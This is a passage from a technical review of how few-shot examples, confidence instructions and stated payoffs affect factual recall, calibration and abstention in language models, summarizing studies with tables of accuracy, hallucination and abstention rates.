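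"Learning" is slightly misleading here. Nobody can learn Grünberg's birth year from Einstein's, so the model must have stored it already. It uses the examples to identify which stored fact to retrieve. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent task learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pairs to a concept it already has.

The in-domain prompt in Head-to-Tail also states its question in words, so it is closer to the worded column of the table. If the comparison holds, the example probably clarified the form of the answer more than it taught ChatGPT the relation. A simple test would be to give the in-domain example a wrong answer of the right type. If ChatGPT's accuracy rose just as much, the correct pairing would not explain the improvement.

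Training experiments also suggest that a model can learn the form of a request separately from the facts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences like "The capital of X is Y." One copy had earlier seen other capitals in five different forms, and the other had seen them only as sentences. Both copies completed the taught sentences almost perfectly. Given the unfamiliar form "- Capital of X:", the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second was never right. Earlier practice with wrong capitals also helped, with average accuracy on two unfamiliar forms of 68%, compared with 1% after practice with sentences alone. Prompts don't retrain a model, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how a wrong example in a prompt could still be useful.

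### Better recall or a better guess?

Another explanation is that examples mainly show the model what type of answer is wanted, and that some of the gain is better guessing. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) reached this view in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* by testing BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They put ten random examples of the same relation before each question, none of which contained the answer. The share of correct predictions rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples corrected 11.8% of all predictions and changed 5.9% from right to wrong.

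To see why, Cao and colleagues ranked the right answer only against candidates of the same type, for example a city against other cities. If the examples had improved recall, the right answer should have ranked higher. Its rank rose for 33% of questions, fell for 31%, and stayed the same for 35%, which is close to what chance would produce. The examples had helped BERT give the right type of answer but had not helped it pick the correct one within that type.

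The effect varied greatly by relation. For questions about a person's employer, the share of predictions that named a business rose by 99 percentage points, but the share that named the right business rose by only 12, and the other 87 points were plausible errors. For questions about religion, the share that named a religion rose by 35 points and the share that named the right one rose by 33. There are only a few common religions, so a model that names one has a good chance of being right.

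BERT had to fill every blank, so plausible errors replaced implausible ones, and total errors still fell. In a chat model that can abstain, the same guidance could turn an "unsure" into a confident wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues' 100-option test provides some evidence that examples do more than show the model what type of answer to give. Its options share a relation, so they are roughly the same type, and type guidance alone should not help a model choose between two languages or two dates. The examples still added 7 points over human-written prompts.

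However, examples can also reveal which answers are common. Several of the 12 relations concern languages or genres, where a few answers cover many subjects. The 50 examples were a random sample, so they would often include the frequent answers. Cao and colleagues showed how much common answers can affect accuracy, using prompts without examples. They built a second test set in which every answer to a given relation was equally common, and BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. BERT's five most frequent predictions for each relation still made up 52% of its answers, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions.

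Guessing can't explain everything either, since no common answer would let Mistral 7B give laureates' exact birth years an average probability of 85%. Cao and colleagues also left models that write text, such as GPT-3, to future research. Examples seem to help through both guessing and recall. Guessing probably contributes most where a few answers are common, and recall where each subject has its own answer.

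### One question, a right answer and a plausible error

Take the prompt "Peter Grünberg was born in". It could call for a town or a year, and an example that ends in a year removes the doubt. The chance that the model gives a particular year is

P(year given) = P(it gives some year) × P(that year, if it gives one).

Showing a model what type of answer is wanted changes how often it gives that type, while better recall changes how often those answers are correct. Suppose a model names a town 60% of the time and a year 40%, but always names a year after seeing one example, and its knowledge of birth years stays the same. When it gives a year, it is right 80% of the time for a famous physicist and 5% for an obscure one.

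| Physicist | Prompt | Right year | Wrong year | Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | No example | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Famous | One example | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Obscure | No example | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| Obscure | One example | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Right and wrong years both become two and a half times as common. If the reference answer is a year, the SimpleQA rules would count a reply that names only a town as not attempted. The example therefore raises A and H and lowers M without changing what the model has learned or how often it declines to answer. It adds four right answers for every wrong one for the famous physicist, but 19 wrong answers for every right one for the obscure physicist. The same effect may partly explain the Head-to-Tail pattern, in which the extra answers were right less often for obscure subjects.

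An experiment could separate the two factors by asking about the same facts with four prompts:

- the question alone;
- the question with the type stated, such as "Answer with a year";
- the question after an example that has the same type of answer but a different relation, such as the year a company was founded;
- the question after an in-domain example.

The model would have to answer every question, and the researchers would measure how it ranks the right answer among options of the same type that are equally common in the test set and absent from the examples. If the in-domain example only worked as well as stating the answer type, it would just be showing the model what type of answer to give. If it also raised the right answer's rank, it would be helping the model identify the relation or recall the fact.

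A model can get an answer right by lucky inference, without recalling the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" just because the name looks Swedish. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly in a widely used test set and judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on such shortcuts. This experiment could also use their checks, which test whether an answer survives several rewordings of the question, whether the subject is well known enough for the model to have stored the fact, and how the model answers questions about invented people. An invented physicist has no birth year, so in a final run that allowed "unsure", any year would be an error. A rise in such errors after the in-domain example would show how much plausible guessing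 the example encourages.

### Do chat models lose facts or access to them?

Instruction tuning, which further trains chat models to follow requests, seems to make some stored facts harder to extract. Wu and colleagues compared 13 tuned models with their base versions on 50 relations, using bare lists and 100 options. Twelve tuned models scored lower. Llama 2 70B fell from 84.6% to 73.9% and Gemma 7B from 74.9% to 51.1%. The exception, a version of Mixtral, gained 0.3 points.

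A chat model might do better with a normal question than with a bare list, which is an unusual input for it. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) compared the usual chat format with unfinished sentences, using 100 questions about the areas of places. The base version of Gemma 3 27B got 88% right when it completed sentences such as "The area of X is". The chat version got 59% in its chat format and 58% when it completed the same kind of sentence, so the chat format did not cause its lower accuracy. The gap between the base and chat versions was only 8 points for the previous generation, Gemma 2 27B, which suggests that the gap depends on the particular tuning and not on instruction tuning in general.

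Khalil and Mourad infer that the tuned model forgot facts, partly because repeated attempts produced the right answer at least once for only 69% of questions, down from 95%. But they sampled each wording only 8 to 12 times, and a model can retain a fact without producing it in far more attempts than that. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a chat model never answered correctly in 128 attempts. After they rewarded the model for correct answers to other questions, it answered 6–13% of the previously missed questions correctly on a single try.

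Examples can restore some of the lost access to knowledge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy on general trivia fell from 65% to 44%. They inspected 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the tuning and incorrectly after it. The format or length of the reply caused 77% of these errors, and with four examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly. Problems with format and length can't fully explain Wu and colleagues' result, because scores on their 100-option test don't depend on how a model phrases its reply.

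The benefit also seems to be largest where tuning has done the most harm. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on facts it already knew and another on facts it didn't. Without examples, the copies scored 40.3% and 28.3% on new questions. With example prompts, some of which included worked reasoning, they scored 43.5% and 41.6%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2. The researchers reported whichever of three prompt sets worked best for the weaker copy, which probably exaggerates its recovery.

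Other kinds of training can make facts easier for a model to recall without examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues used reward-based training to raise the zero-shot accuracy of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Before training, the models they tested often needed 16 or 32 attempts to produce answers that they gave in one or two attempts afterwards. A chat model trained this way may gain less from an in-domain example than one whose tuning has left the same facts hard to recall.

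## Examples that make a model surer than it should be

An example can raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. The model may then give more wrong answers even if its confidence threshold for answering stays the same. Sun and colleagues suspected that this happened in ChatGPT but did not measure its confidence. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured confidence as they added examples, mainly in LLaMA, an early family of base models from Meta.

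They used a standard form of calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. On 60 of them its confidence averages 90%, but only 45 (75%) are right. On the other 40 its confidence averages 50%, and 20 are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

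The measure doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or too cautious. If the model had been only 60% confident in the first group, it would have been too cautious, but the error would still be 0.09. A low error also doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence can be used to decide which answers to withhold. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence on every one has an error of zero, but no confidence threshold would separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

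### From no examples to eight

Zhang and colleagues gave the models 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 8 examples sampled from each task's training set, and averaged ten repeats. Confidence was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer. Four tasks asked for a label, such as the topic of a news article. In the other four, which tested reasoning, the model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. These are the results for LLaMA-30B, with accuracy first and calibration error second:

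| Task | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topic) | 37% / 0.26 | 83% / 0.04 | 82% / 0.05 | 82% / 0.05 | 86% / 0.05 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 67% / 0.02 | 74% / 0.05 | 75% / 0.06 | 75% / 0.05 | 75% / 0.06 |
| CB (similar to RTE) | 50% / 0.07 | 70% / 0.31 | 79% / 0.22 | 81% / 0.19 | 80% / 0.18 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 61% / 0.08 | 93% / 0.16 | 94% / 0.14 | 96% / 0.11 | 96% / 0.08 |
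| Strategy QA | 45% / 0.20 | 62% / 0.15 | 65% / 0.17 | 67% / 0.16 | 67% / 0.15 |
| Commonsense QA | 36% / 0.05 | 59% / 0.23 | 61% / 0.29 | 64% / 0.28 | 65% / 0.29 |
| World Tree | 53% / 0.11 | 57% / 0.21 | 62% / 0.25 | 65% / 0.21 | – |
| OpenBook QA | 39% / 0.04 | 56% / 0.23 | 60% / 0.26 | 65% / 0.21 | 66% / 0.19 |

The first example raised accuracy on all eight tasks and calibration error on every task except AGNews and Strategy QA. The second example raised both again on five tasks. Further examples usually reduced calibration error somewhat, but seldom to its original level. On RTE, CB, Commonsense QA and OpenBook QA, it was still higher with eight examples than with none.

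Some of this error is underconfidence. On SST-2 with one example, the model was right 93% of the time, so overconfidence could have added at most 0.07 to the error. The error was 0.16, so more than half of it must have come from underconfidence. The same check casts doubt on some figures in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The paper reports an error above 0.9 on SST-2 for the tuned model Flan-T5, but also an accuracy of 95%, at which overconfidence could add at most 0.05. Examples clearly lowered Flan-T5's error on only two of the paper's seven tasks.

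On the reasoning tasks, Zhang and colleagues found consistent overconfidence with four examples. On Commonsense QA, average confidence with no examples was at most 40%, because it can differ from accuracy by no more than the calibration error. With four examples, average confidence was about 93% if all of the calibration error was overconfidence. Confidence would then have risen by more than 50 points, while accuracy rose by 29.

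LLaMA had no option to abstain. If it had declined every question where its confidence was below 75%, it would have declined at least 46% of the questions when the prompt contained no examples. With four examples, it would have answered nearly all of them, because almost every answer had a confidence above 80%, and the result would have been an A of about 64% and an H of about 36%.

Larger models also made some of their mistakes with more confidence. For a question about what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralysed, the reference answer is "analyse". The 7B model chose "go somewhere" with 50% confidence, the 13B model "hear news" with 87%, and the 30B model "go somewhere" with 97%. The 30B model's reasoning was that you could go somewhere to see things. In a sample of 100 reasoning questions, confident errors became more common as either model size or the number of examples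 increased.

More examples help more when they differ. With one example, LLaMA-7B scored 74% on SST-2 with an error of 0.10. Eight different examples raised accuracy to 95% and lowered the error to 0.06, while eight copies of the same example raised accuracy only to 82% and increased the error to 0.11. This matters for prompts like the in-domain one in Head-to-Tail, which contains a single example of the same kind as the test question.

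### Why temperature scaling did not repair it

Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfident classifiers. It divides all of a model's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every prediction and a number below 1 raises it, but neither changes which answer the model prefers.

Zhang and colleagues tried three versions on LLaMA 2 7B. They fitted the number once, without examples, and reused it everywhere; or fitted it separately for each number of examples; or fitted it for each exact prompt. The last two columns show the results with one example in the prompt:

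| Correction | SST-2 | CB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.223 | 0.316 |
| Temperature, fitted without examples | 0.216 | 0.252 |
| Temperature, fitted per number of examples | 0.197 | 0.357 |
| Temperature, fitted per prompt | 0.176 | 0.217 |
| Scaling-binning, fitted per prompt | 0.004 | 0.088 |

Fitting the temperature to each prompt worked best, which suggests that the right correction varies from one set of examples to the next. But even that left more than two-thirds of the error, probably because a single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half of its answers but gets 70% of those right, and is 60% confident in the other half but gets 80% of those right. A temperature that lowers the 90% also lowers the 60%, moving it further from 80%.

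Scaling-binning did much better. It fits a correction curve, divides the answers into ten equal groups, and gives every answer the average corrected confidence of its group. The researchers say it brings errors below 0.1, although several of their figures for CB and RTE are slightly above that. Both methods need questions with known answers from the same task. They change only the reported confidence, after the model has answered, so they would not stop a chat model from answering a question it should have declined.

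### Examples the model knows and examples it doesn't

An example's effect might also depend on whether the model could have answered it. An example beyond the model's knowledge might encourage it to produce plausible names, while a familiar one might encourage it to recall. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, using questions with several right answers. They called a question unknown if the model gave none of the answers, known if it gave them all, and half-known if it scored about half.

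Examples that resemble the test question tend to help, so the researchers matched the sets for similarity. They kept only questions whose average similarity to the rest of the training set was close to the median, then drew five for each set. In most cases they averaged over four such sets. The score is an F-score that combines the share of listed answers that are right with the share of right answers that the model listed:

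| Examples | AmbigQA: Llama 2 / GPT-3.5 | QAMPARI: Llama 2 / GPT-3.5 | QUEST: Llama 2 / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0 / 20.0 | 10.3 / 15.0 | 3.4 / 6.0 |
| Unknown | 17.2 / 20.3 | 10.9 / 14.8 | 3.7 / 5.7 |
| Half-known | 18.5 / 21.6 | 11.3 / 15.5 | 4.0 / 6.3 |
| Known | 18.3 / 21.3 | 9.8 / 15.3 | 3.9 / 5.4 |

Half-known examples did best in all six comparisons, though by small margins. On a looser score that gives credit for partly matching names, they did best in four. Known examples beat unknown ones in four comparisons and lost in two, and the difference was never more than 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues therefore report that neither of these two types was clearly better, but they write in their abstract that unknown examples reduce performance, potentially by encouraging hallucination.

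That explanation is a conjecture. Unknown examples did better than random ones in half of the comparisons, and the study did not measure abstention. An F-score falls when a model adds a wrong name or leaves out a right one, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more hallucination.

Some of the study's other results do favour known examples. On two tests of whether one text follows from another, Llama 2 scored 6 to 7 points higher with known examples than with unknown ones, but it scored a point lower on maths problems. In another test, the researchers kept the example questions the same but varied which one of several right answers they showed for each, such as a famous US president or a little-known one. Scores tended to be higher when they showed the answer to which the model assigned a higher probability.

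The clearest sign that examples can change how much a model will say came from the order of the answers in them. When Lee and colleagues put the example answers in alphabetical order, Llama 2 listed about 1.5 more answers per question than when the order was random. On QAMPARI's development questions, it found 12.7% of the right answers, up from 11.7%, but the share of its listed answers that were right fell from 26.3% to 24.5%. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, although alphabetical order contains no information about the facts.

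### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact that it gives correctly under another prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first looked for facts that three small models reliably knew. They asked each question six times with three examples in the prompt, and counted the fact as known if all six answers were right. By this test, Llama 3.1 8B knew the answers to 66% of questions from the trivia set TriviaQA and 31% from Natural Questions.

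They then asked the known questions again with one example and either an instruction to be truthful, a persona such as a hesitant user, an ordinary set of instructions, or a careless scenario. The careless scenario, written with spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a hard test where guessing is better than leaving a blank.

Between 4% and 14% of answers about known facts were wrong. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but said "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and an example about who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The careless scenario caused only 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points more errors than the instruction to be truthful, so carelessness in the prompt explains few of the errors. The switch from three examples to one may explain more, but none of the four conditions used one example with no added text,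 so the results can't separate the effect of removing examples from that of the wording.

The models gave many of these wrong answers with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they counted answers as high-certainty if they were above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were high-certainty. Under ordinary instructions, Mistral 7B got about 9% of the Natural Questions facts it had answered correctly six times out of six wrong, and about 40% of such errors were high-certainty by the first measure. That would be nearly 4% of those known facts.

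*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from much the same group, found a similar range, 10% to 40%, with the Alice and Bob scenario and with a polite request from a child doing a school project. The confident errors recurred across the two prompts more than chance would explain. Of the TriviaQA facts that Llama got confidently wrong under at least one prompt, 27% were confidently wrong under both, compared with about 4% for errors picked at random. A stricter threshold would catch some of these errors, but would also reject correct answers that the model was less certain of.

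In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) instead started with closed-book questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, and tried other wordings, instructions and sampling settings. The models got 62% of these questions right at least once. One right answer is a much weaker standard of knowledge than six out of six. Gemma answered its median recovered question correctly on only 17% of the rewordings, and Llama on 13%, so some of the recoveries may have been lucky guesses.

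Together, these studies show that a model can give a confident wrong answer even when it has learned the fact. None of them changed only the example, so they do not show that an in-domain example causes such errors.

### Stated confidence in newer chat models

Users of commercial models often cannot see the probabilities behind an answer, so researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time.

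The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on difficulty. Most models were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on hard logic problems. When the researchers asked for a person's age at death to within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34%, but their guesses had a 10% chance of being right. If confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, overconfidence will be worst for obscure facts. This would fit the Head-to-Tail experiment, in which the extra answers were least often right in the tail.

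On the same lifespan questions, models that reason before answering had average confidence closer to their average score. Across all levels of difficulty, they averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, while the ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%.

Models now differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some about the exact words of well-known books. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

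Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and Claude was underconfident on every type of question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the score a model would get by claiming total certainty on every question and answering 63% of them correctly. It was one of the newest models in the test, so calibration does not always improve with each release.

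In a September 2026 test, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* also found a wide gap between stated confidence and accuracy, although the models it tested could work from documents. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

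These results concern how sure newer models are, and they leave open what examples do to that confidence.

### From labels to facts, and from base models to chat models

Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect with the first example, which showed LLaMA what the task was. LLaMA identified only 37% of news topics correctly without examples and 83% with one. Current chat models can usually interpret a plainly worded question without examples, so a first example has less to add.

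In Head-to-Tail, ChatGPT's H fell by one or two points overall when the prompt went from no examples to two general ones. One of the two was answered "unsure", which may have held errors down. H rose sharply only later, when an in-domain example replaced a general one and the number of examples stayed the same. LLaMA's change from no examples to one is therefore a poor guide to that rise. The classification results make inflated confidence a plausible cause of ChatGPT's extra errors, but they cannot show how much of the rise it explains.

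Chat models also tend to start out more confident than base models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Tuning raised average accuracy from 68% to 72%, but it also raised average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised the error further, to 0.22. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that tuned versions of LLaMA were more accurate but less well calibrated than their base models.

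The pattern has exceptions. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested how well models identify what a user wants, tuning worsened calibration in five pairs of models and improved it in three. A model that already states 98% confidence can hardly become surer, so an example would have to raise H in some other way, such as by making the model less likely to reply "unsure".

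Stated confidence also depends on whether an answer appears to come from the model or the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as a user's suggestion. The models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, depending on the confidence measure. Few-shot prompts for chat models often present the example answers as the model's earlier replies, as Simhi and colleagues did with their tuned models. Comparisons between prompts should therefore keep that format fixed, because the effect of a format change could be mistaken for an effect of the examples.

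A direct test would ask a current chat model the same factual questions under the zero-shot, general and in-domain prompts, and require it to answer and state its confidence each time. A second run would allow it to answer "unsure". Together, the two runs would distinguish inflated confidence from better recall and from a greater willingness to answer when uncertain.

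## Telling a model to answer only when confident

If a prompt can make a model too ready to answer, the obvious remedy is to tell it not to answer when unsure. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this at Meta in *ConfRAG*, using Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight chat model. They first asked it factual questions with no instructions, then added a prompt telling it to answer only if confident and otherwise to reply "I am unsure about the answer".

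The questions came from four sources. The researchers used the Head-to-Tail scripts to generate 600 questions from DBpedia and 600 from IMDb, and they took all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The remaining 642 came from CRAG, a benchmark that mixes simple questions with ones that require comparison or reasoning.

### The instruction on its own

| Questions | Prompt | A | H | M | Attempted accuracy |
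|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | No instructions | 52.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 67% |
| DBpedia | Only if confident | 47.0 | 26.2 | 26.8 | 64% |
| IMDb | No instructions | 44.8 | 21.0 | 34.2 | 68% |
| IMDb | Only if confident | 40.7 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 64% |
| SimpleQA | No instructions | 20.0 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 36% |
| SimpleQA | Only if confident | 16.8 | 35.2 | 48.0 | 32% |
| CRAG | No instructions | 58.7 | 25.7 | 15.6 | 70% |
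| CRAG | Only if confident | 57.5 | 20.2 | 22.3 | 74% |

With the instruction, Llama abstained more often on all four sets, but CRAG was the only one where the answers it gave up were mostly wrong. Accuracy on CRAG fell by 1.2 points and errors fell by 5.5, which is worthwhile if the penalty λ for a wrong answer is above about 0.2. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell by 3.2 points and errors by 0.7, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 4.6. On DBpedia and IMDb, accuracy fell and errors did not, so no penalty would justify the instruction. Those two sets have only 600 questions each, so some of the changes could be due to chance, but the loss of accuracy on SimpleQA is too large to be.

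Huang and colleagues attribute the uneven results to poor calibration. When they asked Llama to state its confidence, only 33% of the CRAG answers it gave with 80% confidence were right. Telling a model to answer "only if confident" has little effect when the model is confident about most of its mistakes.

The effect also depends on whether the model is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and withholds the two answers it is least sure of. If it is less sure of all three wrong answers than of any right one, both withheld answers are wrong, leaving seven right and one wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to accuracy, on average it withholds 1.4 right answers and 0.6 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it attempts stays at 70%.

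Llama seems to have been much too confident on CRAG, but still more accurate when it was more confident. About 70% of its attempted answers were right overall, so the ones it gave with 80% confidence were probably among its least accurate.

However, even if Llama's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, that would not fully explain the SimpleQA result. If Llama had withheld SimpleQA answers at random, it would have lost about 1.4 points of right answers and 2.5 points of wrong ones. It actually lost more than twice the expected 1.4 points of right answers. Either Llama was less sure of its right answers than of its wrong ones, or something else in the prompt turned right answers into wrong ones. The second explanation is quite possible, because the added prompt also told Llama to give short answers without reasoning. A third run, using the same prompt without the sentence about confidence,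 would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Smaller models responded to the same prompt very differently. On SimpleQA, Qwen 2.5 7B's abstention rate rose from 21.6% to 71.5%. Its error rate fell from 74.5% to 26.8%, but its accuracy also fell, from 3.8% to 1.7%. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 5% to 6%, so it was abstaining almost indiscriminately. Gemma 3 4B still answered about 99% of the questions, nearly all of them incorrectly.

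### Training a model to follow the instruction

Huang and colleagues then trained Llama to act on the instruction, and called the result ConfQA. They asked the original model 3,000 DBpedia questions, split equally between head, torso and tail. If it answered correctly, the training example paired the question with the reference answer. If it answered wrongly, the example paired the question with "I am unsure about the answer". The prompt about confidence accompanied every training example. These are the trained model's results with and without that prompt:

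| Questions | No instructions: A / H / M | Only if confident: A / H / M |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 49.0 / 17.5 / 33.5 | 31.5 / 5.2 / 63.3 |
| SimpleQA | 17.3 / 26.8 / 55.8 | 4.9 / 2.1 / 93.1 |
| CRAG | 57.0 / 23.4 / 19.6 | 39.4 / 4.4 / 56.2 |

On these three sets, the prompt raised the abstention rate by 4 to 7 points before training and by 30 to 37 points after. The trained model's abstentions were also much better targeted. On SimpleQA, the prompt raised the trained model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 39% to 70%.

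The low error rates came with far fewer correct answers. For every 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the original model without instructions gave 200 right answers and 359 wrong ones, while the trained model with the instruction gave 49 right and 21 wrong. That is 94% fewer errors and about three-quarters fewer correct answers. The trained model with the instruction scores higher than the original if λ is above about 0.45, but above about 2.3 a model that always abstained would score higher still. On DBpedia, the trained model's right answers fell by 20.5 points and its wrong answers by 20.8, so at λ = 1 the score hardly changed (26.0 before, 26.3 after).

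Without the prompt, the trained model still answered 17.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so with the prompt it left out correct answers to at least 12% of the questions. This suited the researchers, who wanted "unsure" to trigger a web search, but without a search the user loses those answers.

Two variants show how much depended on what the training examples demonstrated. In one, Huang and colleagues kept the same 3,000 questions but always supplied the reference answer, even where Llama had been wrong. With the instruction in place, this model got 17.8% of SimpleQA questions right and 68.4% wrong. Compared with the untrained model under the same instruction, its accuracy was one percentage point higher and its error rate 33 points higher. The examples had taught it to answer despite the instruction to do so only when confident. In the other variant, a question counted as known only if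 Llama also answered it consistently in at least four of five attempts. That model abstained on 99.1% of SimpleQA questions.

### Stating what a mistake costs

Telling a model to answer only when "confident" doesn't specify how confident it must be, so the model has to guess the threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the prompt, along with the matching penalty for wrong answers.

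Kalai and colleagues' argument is partly about fairness. If a benchmark doesn't state how it scores errors, a cautious model and a bold one are each best for some users, and their ranking depends on a scoring choice that was left out of the prompt. One model could rank first at every confidence threshold if the benchmark stated the threshold and the model adjusted its behaviour to match. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration and suggest testing for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different stated thresholds. They leave open whether existing models have it.

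Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, ran a very similar test. They gave GPT-5 mini the 14,267 questions of PopQA, a benchmark with many obscure facts. In the prompt, they told the model it would gain one point for a correct answer and lose one for a wrong answer. In some versions, they also offered a reward for "I don't know".

A reward for abstaining raises the confidence at which an answer is worth giving. If a wrong answer costs λ and an abstention earns γ (gamma), answering pays better on average when p − λ(1 − p) is greater than γ, that is, when

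p > (λ + γ) / (1 + λ).

With γ = 0 this is the rule from the start of the report. With λ = 1, raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 should move the threshold from 60% to 90%. The researchers report the share of questions answered and the share of those answers that were wrong, and A and H follow from the two:

| Announced reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Share answered | A | H | Wrong share of answers |
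|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50% (if it is worth 0) | 84.8% | 43.6 | 41.2 | 48.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 40.2 | 28.6 | 41.6% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 40.1 | 28.8 | 41.8% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 39.7 | 28.5 | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 38.9 | 25.9 | 40.0% |

Mentioning a reward lowered the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered by 16 percentage points, but the size of the reward made little difference. When the break-even point was 90% confidence, a model that followed the rule and judged its confidence accurately would get at most 10% of its answers wrong, but GPT-5 mini got 40% wrong.

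Even the small drop at the bottom of the table may not be caused by the threshold. Zong and colleagues also started from a reward of 0.4 and multiplied all three payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves the break-even point at 70%. The share of questions answered still varied from 64.0% to 68.9%, a slightly wider range than the table shows for rewards of 0.2 to 0.8. GPT-4o mini varied less, answering between 61% and 62% of questions at all four scales.

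Results with more extreme point values confirm that GPT-5 mini was not calculating the best policy. When a wrong answer lost 100 points, answering made sense only above 99.4% confidence, but 42.5% of the model's answers were still wrong. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer earned only one, the best policy was never to answer. The model abstained much more often, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

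The payoff wording was still useful because the model mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. All these prompts required a best guess after any "I don't know", so the researchers could check whether the model would have been right. With a reward of 0.4, GPT-5 mini abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong and 10% of those it would have got right. Adding the reward lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and errors by 12.4 points, a net gain for any λ above about 0.3. The required guess may have made the model more likely to abstain, though, since it could still give its answer in the same reply.

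General advice changed how often the model answered more than the reward values did. When Zong and colleagues kept the reward at 0.4 and added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, the share of questions answered fell from 68.9% to 56.4%. With the principles, the model answered 36.4% of all questions correctly (A) and 20.0% incorrectly (H). If its best guesses are counted too, it got about 45% of all questions right with or without the principles, so they changed how often it answered rather than how much it could recall.

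They also tested the plainest instruction, which was to say "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the PopQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%, and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. The researchers regard GPT-5 mini's 29% as excessive caution, but whether it is excessive depends on the penalty λ. Under the plain instruction, its A was 22.6% and its H was 6.4%, so at λ = 1 it scored 16.2, close to the 16.4 it scored with payoffs and principles. The plain instruction scores better than the longer prompt at higher penalties and worse at lower ones.

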